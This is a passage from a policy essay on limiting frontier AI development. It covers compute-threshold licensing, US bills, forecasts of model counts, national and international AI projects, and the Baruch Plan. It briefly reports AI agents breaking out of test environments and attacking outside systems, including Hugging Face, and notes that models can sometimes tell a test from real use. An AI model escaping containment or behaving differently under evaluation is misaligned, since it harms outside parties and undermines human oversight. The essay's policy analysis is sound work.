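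The rule also has a weakness for counting critical attempts, because it measures developers against the current leader, while danger presumably depends on what a system can do, regardless of its rank. If some level of capability is dangerous, a company seven months behind the leader will make its own critical attempt about seven months later, unless something stops it or the first attempt ends in catastrophe. On that view, all nine developers in the table could count, and so could others further back.

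### Fewer firms, or the same attempts under another name?

The urn argument depends on how many more attempts these people and computers will make. The CMA found that Inflection's team carried on with its plans inside a much richer company, so there was one fewer independent developer, but its capacity to train models remained. Cursor's deal is similar, since its team wanted more chips to build stronger models.

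Some deals probably did prevent an attempt. Character.AI and 01.AI stopped competing to train the largest models, and Adept gave up its plans for bigger ones. But these companies may never have been likely to reach a dangerous level. Suppose a start-up had a one-in-ten chance of reaching it and would then have made one critical attempt. Closing the start-up would prevent a tenth of an attempt on average. If its researchers then gave a larger company more than a one-in-ten chance of making an extra attempt, the deal would have raised the expected number of attempts.

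The speed of the leading companies probably matters more than any of these deals. Epoch AI counted 17 successive models at the top of its index from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Some of these models replaced another from the same company. Between April and October 2025, the lead passed from o3 to o3-pro, then to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5 Pro, all built by OpenAI. Closing every other laboratory in those six months would not have prevented any of those four records, unless OpenAI had slowed down once it had no rivals.

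If the models had already been past the danger point, each of those releases might have involved one or more new critical attempts. The deals since 2023 have left fewer smaller challengers, but there is little sign that they have reduced the number of critical attempts the industry is heading towards. They may have increased that number where they gave strong teams more computing power.

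## Can licences and compute thresholds keep the number of developers small?

If the market is not reducing the number of critical attempts by itself, a government that wants fewer would have to use the law. The usual proposal is to require developers to get a licence before they train or release a model whose training computation exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. No developer in the United States or the European Union needs such a licence today.

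### How a licence limits entry

A licensing law must first define who needs a licence. The danger comes from what a model can do, which nobody knows exactly until it exists. But developers have to plan the amount of computation before training starts, so a threshold in FLOP lets officials identify large training runs in advance.

The law also has to specify whether developers need a licence to train a model or only to release it. If they need one only for release, a refusal keeps the model from customers, but the company's own staff may already have been using it for months. If they need one for training, a refusal can prevent the attempt, but the regulator would have no finished model to test and would have to judge the developer's plans, security and earlier models instead.

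The effect of a licence also depends on whether it covers a company or a single training run. A company with a five-year licence could make any number of critical attempts before it expired. To control the number of attempts directly, a regulator would have to approve each run and each large increase in capability after it.

Even a regulator that rarely refused anyone would deter some applicants, because much of the cost of a licence is the same for small and large companies. Suppose a start-up expects to spend $400 million on a model and earn $500 million from it. A licence adds $50 million in testing and paperwork, and there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator will refuse permission after the money is spent. The start-up now expects to earn $400 million on average and spend $450 million, so it stays out. A large company that expects to earn $5 billion from the same model goes ahead.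 Without the risk of refusal, the start-up would still have expected a $50 million profit, so the fixed cost alone would not have deterred it.

Licensing can also delay releases. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Since 2024 the most capable model has typically kept its lead for about seven weeks. A newcomer that had to wait six months might find its model no longer near the frontier, while an established company could rely on income from its existing products.

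A licence that works in this way mostly deters the developers who were least likely to reach a dangerous level. The leading companies would carry on, and they account for most of the expected critical attempts. To reduce those attempts, the regulator would have to refuse licences to the leading companies.

A licence could also make each attempt safer. In the earlier example of twenty attempts with a 5% risk each, the total risk was 64%. If the regulator's tests caught three in five of the systems that would have failed, in time for it to stop them, the risk per attempt would fall to 2% and the total to about 33%. Cutting attempts from twenty to eight, with the risk of each still at 5%, would reduce the total by about as much. But the tests would have to be done before the system could do irreparable harm, and they would have to work on models that can sometimes tell a test from real use.

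### From Altman's testimony to the bills before Congress

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that developers whose models passed a set level of capability should need a licence, which a new agency could revoke (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). His prepared statement suggested licensing and testing requirements for both developing and releasing such models (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2023). A capability threshold is more closely related to the danger than a compute threshold, but it is harder to apply before training.

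That July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They doubted that the industry could regulate itself adequately, and listed licensing among the ways a government could enforce safety standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released an outline for a law. According to AGORA's copy of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The outline did not limit the number of licences, so every company that met the conditions could have had one.

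CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would first have to define what it was licensing, which Congress never did. In May 2025 Altman told senators that the country needed to keep doing what had worked and avoid a silly mistake. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

Hawley and Blumenthal's next bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was milder than their outline. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a system must meet, so a company could take part, receive an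 alarming report and release its model anyway. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so it would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

The bill is best understood as preparation for a licensing regime. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan recommending licensing requirements. The bill's programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A researcher at MIRI welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) because it would give the government an institution to build on and a better view of what developers were doing.

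Interest revived in September 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS) covered another bill, introduced by Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim.

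The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would create a stronger power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This could stop a critical attempt inside a company, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could not. Unlike a licensing requirement, however, it would leave the Secretary to make the case, because a developer could proceed without approval until the Secretary noticed a danger and could justify acting on it.

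The bill closest to a full licensing regime comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and further approval before deploying them. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue these permissions, and advanced development would pause until its rules were ready. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

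The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The summary in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. If courts read the definition literally, the licensing regime would apply only to systems below AGI, and no one in the United States could legally try to build AGI or anything stronger.

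These bills have been more likely to pass since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but their prospects are still not good. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Democrats will hold 56 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who in September called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, could veto anything that passed. The roundup also relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. For now, federal policy on releases rests on a June 2026 executive order, under which developers may choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

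### What existing laws require

Existing laws impose duties on frontier developers but don't limit their number. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can request that a provider withdraw a model and can fine a provider that refuses, but a provider that carries out its duties doesn't need prior approval.

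California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws.

These duties add some fixed cost, but a safety framework and an incident hotline would hardly change the plans of companies that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading system. The laws may still help with consolidation indirectly, because a government needs to know who is training what before it can enforce a stricter rule.

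### How many models a threshold would catch

A regulator that had to approve every model above a threshold would need to know how many to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made the most detailed public forecast, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They projected the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one estimate of 3.4 and another of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower.
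2. They assigned part of it to training models for release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of that training computation.
4. They divided the training computation among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
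5. They filled each size range with randomly sized models until its share ran out, then counted the models above each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median cumulative number of models released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 |
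| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 |

Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and from 45 to 148 above 10^26.

Kumar and Manning's forecast of 23 models for 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. The match is a weaker test of the forecast because they had set the size of the largest 2024 model to its real value, taken to be GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Their intervals also contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had built the forecast partly from those years' data.

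The totals include models from every country, which no single regulator could reach, but leave out obscure models and companies that modify somebody else's model. The number needing approval could therefore be higher or lower.

More importantly for consolidation, the forecast counts models rather than developers, and one company can release several models a year. Kumar and Manning did assume that more developers would train at the largest scale, and pointed to xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers, although Inflection had lost its team to Microsoft more than a year earlier. Even without new developers, the number of models could grow as they predict if a few companies each released more.

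The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If the same threshold applied to approvals, the median forecast implies that about 40 new models would need approval in 2027 and 48 in 2028, before subtracting foreign models and those the law deterred. A department with enough specialists could examine 40 models a year, but it would have much more trouble supervising every later round of training for each one.

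Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds tied to the largest training run. If a regulator covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest run so far, the median number of new models to examine would stay at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the number in any one year could be as low as 6 or as high as 35. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. Whether it would catch the dangerous models depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less computation.

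### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It improves as researchers find better training methods, data and model designs. If it improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a third as much next year and a twenty-seventh as much, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years. A model with that capability would then be below both the American and European thresholds. It would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years.

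Threefold is a reasonable central figure, but the estimates vary. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Over three years, this range makes a large difference:

| Halving time | Improvement per year | What a capability needing 10^26 FLOP would need after three years |
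|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. It could now be faster. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight months later with a seventh of the computation, the rate would be about eighteenfold a year. But this is a single pair of models, and DeepSeek could also have saved computation by learning from stronger models that others had already trained.

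The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold every year. This would be slow under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because Congress would have to approve any new definition the Secretary of Energy proposed. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year over the seven years of the bill's programme, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would need about 4.6 × 10^22 by the end. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold itself.

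Lowering the threshold also means covering far more models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, seven models exceeded 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025. To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2028. By then, 165 models would already exceed 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would have to check these models even though many would be badly trained or out of date and pose no danger.

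A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run rises as runs grow, even though the computation needed for a given capability falls. Suppose that today's largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, and a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the computation needed for the capability falls threefold a year, then in three years the threshold will be 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP and the capability will need only 3.7 × 10^24. A developer could then reach the capability with less than a thousandth of the threshold. This kind of threshold makes sense only if danger comes mainly from being far ahead of everyone else.

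### Computation after pre-training

The effect of a threshold also depends on which computation it counts. A law that counted only pre-training would miss much of what now makes models capable. California's law adds the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building AGI. He would count the computation used to prepare data and fine-tune a model and, if the model learned from a larger model's outputs, the computation used to train the larger one. A small company that used little computation to copy a larger model's abilities would then have the larger model's total added to its own. The rule is sensible in principle, but an official would have to find out whose outputs the company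 had used, and the company might not admit it or even know.

Training totals leave out the computation used to run a finished model, although letting a model work longer on a problem can make it markedly more capable. Aguirre therefore proposes two limits: 10^27 FLOP for training, and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. A system running at that speed would take about 116 days to use as much computation as the training limit allows. Developers below the limits would still have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and anyone building a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would need to have a safety plan approved before training it. The limits would eventually depend on a treaty, which could lower them as algorithms improved.

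### Regulating companies instead of models

Some people conclude that the law should target companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing the rules on features of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Once a company was covered, a regulator could examine everything it did, including small training runs, later improvements and internal use. The regulator would not need to decide where one model ended and the next began.

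This approach suits consolidation better in one respect, because the regulator would have a short list of organisations it could supervise, perhaps fewer than ten. California already combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test for its heaviest duties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* likewise defines frontier developers and large frontier developers separately.

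But spending thresholds also become less effective over time. If reaching a dangerous level takes $1 billion of computation today, and efficiency improves threefold a year, it will take about $37 million in three years, even if chips do not get cheaper. A $1 billion threshold would then cover the leading companies but miss a well-organised start-up. The arrangement would probably work best while the first few companies were approaching the dangerous level. Later, the regulator would need a way to find small developers, including those abroad.

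### What happened in nuclear power

The US nuclear industry is a useful comparison because entry collapsed under strict licensing. A company traditionally needed a construction permit before it started building a power reactor and an operating licence when it finished. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not approve construction of a new power plant until 2012.

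Part of the reason was cost. Regulators changed safety requirements during construction, so builders had to redo work and pay interest for longer. Applying is expensive even for a small reactor. NuScale has said it spent more than $500 million preparing the application for approval of its design. A requirement that expensive would put most AI start-ups out of business, though the largest technology companies could afford it.

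The licensing rules were only part of the reason the nuclear industry stayed small. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. At most, this history suggests that strict licensing can keep an industry small when its product is already barely profitable. AI developers, by contrast, have investors eager to pay for larger models, and the cost of repeating an earlier result falls every year.

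Utilities also kept running their existing reactors and finishing plants that already had permits, and the number of reactors in operation rose until about 1990. If frontier AI followed the same path, strict licensing would keep out newcomers first, while the companies already at the frontier continued making attempts.

### Who benefits from a licence?

The standard objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. An established developer might welcome expensive rules because its smaller rivals could not afford them. BigDATAwire reported that some people greeted Altman's licensing proposal with disdain while other experts applauded it. The senators' friendliness towards Altman added to the concern about capture. Understanding AI noted that Blumenthal told reporters Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

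Supporters can reply that a threshold exempts small companies, so a start-up making an ordinary product would pay nothing. The 2023 framework also included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. And some people who want strict rules would gain little from them commercially. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed a bill that would stop their employers' most advanced work.

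Altman's change of tone in 2025 doesn't settle whether OpenAI wanted licences only to hold back competitors. A company with that motive might have been expected to keep asking for them, but it could also have stopped because the government had lost interest in regulation and asking no longer brought any advantage.

Somebody who wants fewer critical attempts is partly aiming to keep newcomers out, so the gain to incumbents is not a decisive objection. The more serious danger is that the regulator would depend on those incumbents for expertise, jobs and national prestige, and would never refuse them. The public would then suffer from weaker competition while the leading companies made as many attempts as before.

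Nuclear regulation offers a partial remedy. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. Congress split it up, largely because of that conflict, and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator could likewise be separate from any agency that promotes AI, and have the power to stop training and internal use as well as release. It would also need to use that power on a company whose shareholders, customers and military clients all wanted the next model.

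## What would a single national project change?

A government could run frontier AI development itself as a single project instead of licensing several companies. This would reduce the number of critical attempts if the project absorbed the existing developers and made fewer attempts than they would have made in total. Most people who have proposed such a project for the United States have a different goal, which is to reach AGI before China does.

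### What the proposals aim at

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to a start-up. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the government. The country would then have roughly one frontier developer, as a side effect of a project meant to beat China. But he hoped the project would have a long enough lead to slow down for some months and work on safety.

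In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Despite the name, the commission asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies through long contracts and give them priority for supplies, not to create a single developer. The plan would probably have led to more critical attempts, and earlier ones.

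The autumn 2026 calls for nationalization are about ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few very rich men should not own a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He mentions researchers who fear that AI will kill everyone, but his main concern is who controls it. In his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls this "a sovereignty question" and wants the owners to get nothing. A publicly owned company could make as many critical attempts as a private one, so his plan would reduce the number only if the new owners chose to make fewer.

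### What the US government has done

The Trump administration has compared its AI efforts to the Manhattan Project but has not combined AI development into one project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the Energy Department called AI "the next Manhattan Project". In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test ideas. A month later the department announced partnership agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but each of these companies still trains its own models.

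The government has come closest to acting against a frontier developer in its dispute with Anthropic. The company lost its Defense Department contract because it objected to certain uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the courts have found unlawful (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Anthropic kept training and releasing frontier models throughout.

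Trump has also been open to the government owning part of the companies. In June 2026 he told reporters that a "partnership" with the companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). None of these measures has reduced the number of developers.

Running the only American project would give the administration the power to prevent critical attempts, but its stated aims suggest it would have little wish to do so. Its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", sets dominance over other countries as the main goal. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

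### From contracts to public ownership

The government's mildest tool is an ordinary contract, in which it pays a company for its work and attaches conditions on security, testing or access. The company can refuse, and it remains free to do other work with its own money.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to create a single project without buying any company. The Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If officials sent the necessary AI chips and data centre capacity to one project, nobody else could do a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act allows this, but notes that its feasibility is contested,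 especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Buying shares would be less disruptive. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. But a minority shareholder usually can't stop a training run, and a government that profits from the company has one more reason to let the run continue.

Full public ownership would almost certainly require a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Ackerman wants to use the Act to take the companies without paying their owners, so his plan would conflict with both the Act's current limits and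 the compensation requirement.

### Control of several companies, or a merger into one

A government can own several companies and leave them separate, as France did in 1982 when it nationalised dozens of banks and several large industrial groups, most of which kept operating under their own names. It can also run companies as one system without owning them. The US government did this with the railways from December 1917 until it handed them back in 1920, and their shareholders received rent.

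If the US government bought five AI companies and let each continue its own training programme, there would still be five frontier developers, but one owner could order all of them to stop. Merging them into one programme with a shared stock of chips could eliminate four duplicate attempts, but it could also bring the next attempt forward. If the largest training run would otherwise grow fourfold a year, pooling the chips of four equal companies would make next year's run possible now.

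A merger would also cover only one country. Of the nine developers in the earlier table of Epoch's scores, five are American-owned and four are Chinese. If each made one independent attempt with a 5% risk, the total risk would be about 37%. Merging the five American developers into one, with the same risk per attempt, would leave five developers worldwide and lower the total risk to about 23%. But the gain would disappear if China reacted by racing and the risk at each Chinese developer rose from 5% to just under 10%.

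Barnett and Scher point out that a government could also back one company or build its own laboratory. Neither would reduce the number of developers unless the government also stopped the others. If five developers each carried an independent 5% risk, adding a sixth with the same risk would raise the combined risk from 22.6% to 26.5%.

### Which safety measures need a single project?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, and proposes seven features:

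1. **Reporting.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computation grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. They would have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
2. **Pauses.** Any worried staff member could halt a training run at once, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.
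3. **A board.** Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid large training runs and certain internal uses of models.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would check the project's safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate office would track foreign AI progress and prepare for events such as stolen weights, threats of war or an attempted coup by people inside the project.
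6. **Verification.** A separate team would develop ways to check that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over AI research and how far they could speed it up.

Reporting and audit could work in any company, and neither verification nor the crisis office depends on a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the verification team outside the main project, perhaps in a national laboratory, where it could cooperate with foreign researchers more easily. A merger would matter more for one of the crisis office's plans, a pause in American frontier training, because with several companies the government would first need the power to stop them all. The United States would tell China about the pause and ideally give it verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities that prompted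 it.

A single project would help the pause rules most. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could set one list of danger thresholds without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Companies today write their own thresholds, and she notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead. Limits on automated research have the same weakness when companies compete. But a regulator could impose common thresholds and limits on several companies, so both depend more on one authority covering every developer than on having only one developer.

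Board oversight is harder to reproduce with many developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, but they delegate much of their work to nearly 3,000 employees because the agency oversees dozens of power plants. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a board for one AI project could decide the most important questions itself. A board could perhaps do the same for three companies, but it would have less time for each.

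Under her checkpoint rules, technical staff would have to make a safety case before and after pre-training, before any internal use, and before the model got access to more systems or data. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. The board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that nobody will be able to make a convincing case for much more advanced models in time, so the project would probably have to pause. Of everything in her design, these rules would most clearly reduce critical attempts, but only if the government that created the project to win a race accepted the delay.

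### MIRI's assessment

Barnett and Scher compared a US national project with three other scenarios, including a "light-touch" one in which private companies continue much as they do now. They used their own judgement to rate the scenarios on risks such as "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
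| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

They expect a national project to reduce misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other criminals. But they rate the risk of loss of control as high with or without the project, even though Scher's own urn argument is a reason to have fewer developers. These positions are partly compatible, because the urn argument is also a reason to draw from the urn slowly and stop when the evidence is bad, whereas the project they describe would hurry to build AI far smarter than human experts, with little time for caution. The ratings are also coarse, so a "high" risk could fall a good deal and still be rated "high".

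Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail:

- The US lead is too small.
- Dangerous capabilities spread.
- War breaks out.
- Progress stalls for lack of computing power or better methods.
- The AI is misaligned.
- The AI doesn't provide a decisive military advantage.
- The government abuses its new power or is unable to use it.

Any one of the seven would stop the project from achieving its goals. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, independently of the others, it would have only about a 48% chance of avoiding all seven.

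Barnett and Scher do see one advantage for people who want a halt. A government that had already centralised AI development would have fewer developers to coordinate if it later decided to slow down or stop. The project could also switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. But its leaders would have to recognise that their strategy was too dangerous after investing heavily in it, and Barnett and Scher think the rush would make problems harder to notice.

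### Is the Manhattan Project a good comparison?

Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that in both fields a few individuals can make decisions that endanger millions of people. But voters elect the US president, and Congress can impeach him, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. This difference could be an argument for public control, although Gibbons herself calls for oversight and rules that apply to every developer.

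In the same War on the Rocks article, Gibbons also objects that governments guard nuclear weapons closely and build in protections against unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. A secret government project could remove much of that difference by keeping its models to itself, but it would still have to contain them, which is harder than guarding a bomb. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with such dangers, but a project designed as a race would give it less.

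The Manhattan Project outlasted its original justification, and a national AI project might also continue at full speed after its own had gone. Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to support atomic research because he feared that Germany might build a bomb first. According to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*, Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to completing a bomb, but the project carried on and tested its first bomb in July 1945.

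The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, a working atomic bomb. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI has no single threshold that gives a decisive or permanent advantage. If so, a national AI project meant to stay ahead would have no obvious point at which to stop, and each more capable system it built could be another critical attempt.

The Manhattan Project doesn't fit as a model for ownership either, because the US government had no atomic bomb industry to nationalise. It paid for new plants and hired private companies such as DuPont to build and run them. The country had built three bombs by 1945, five years after a government committee allocated only $6,000 for graphite, a material needed for early experiments, according to Cirincione.

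Within the United States, the Manhattan Project raised the number of serious attempts to build an atomic bomb from about none to one. It also absorbed one foreign effort, when Britain agreed in 1943 to combine its research with the American programme. A national AI project would start with several companies already training frontier models and spending hundreds of billions of dollars. If the government copied the Manhattan Project by building a new laboratory and left those companies running, it would add a developer. To reduce the number of attempts, it would have to make successful American companies stop training frontier models, which the Manhattan Project never had to do with a domestic competitor.

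## What would a single international project look like?

An international project could cover every frontier developer if enough governments agreed to run it together and ban frontier training everywhere else. A merger of American companies would leave Chinese developers training their own models. The United States proposed a similar international arrangement for atomic energy in 1946. The proposal failed, and AI proposals would face some of the same difficulties.

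### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for the Authority to own or manage all atomic activities that threatened world security, and to control the world's uranium. It would license safer work, such as research reactors. It would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could catch cheats only if it knew more than they did.

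A monopoly would have made inspection easier. Inspectors could have treated any dangerous plant outside the Authority as a violation, instead of having to find out what each country's plants were really doing. A single AI project would have the same advantage over a licensing regime, because officials wouldn't need to judge whether a large outside training run met the license conditions.

Baruch took most of the plan from a State Department report that Robert Oppenheimer helped write. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on swift punishment for violators that no great power could veto. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban atomic weapons first and work out how to check compliance afterwards.

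Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changed its position. At the end of 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the UN never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

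Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

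Inspection was another problem, because enough access to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. American support was weak too, since many officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

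Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case, and they list differences that would make international control easier in some ways and harder in others. Today's great powers know more about each other, and their economic systems differ less. But private companies are developing AI, and inspectors would find it harder to verify than nuclear work. AI's military value also has no obvious limit. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, it gains little from having more of them, but it may always want better AI.

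### MAGIC, a monopoly with a mandate to go slowly

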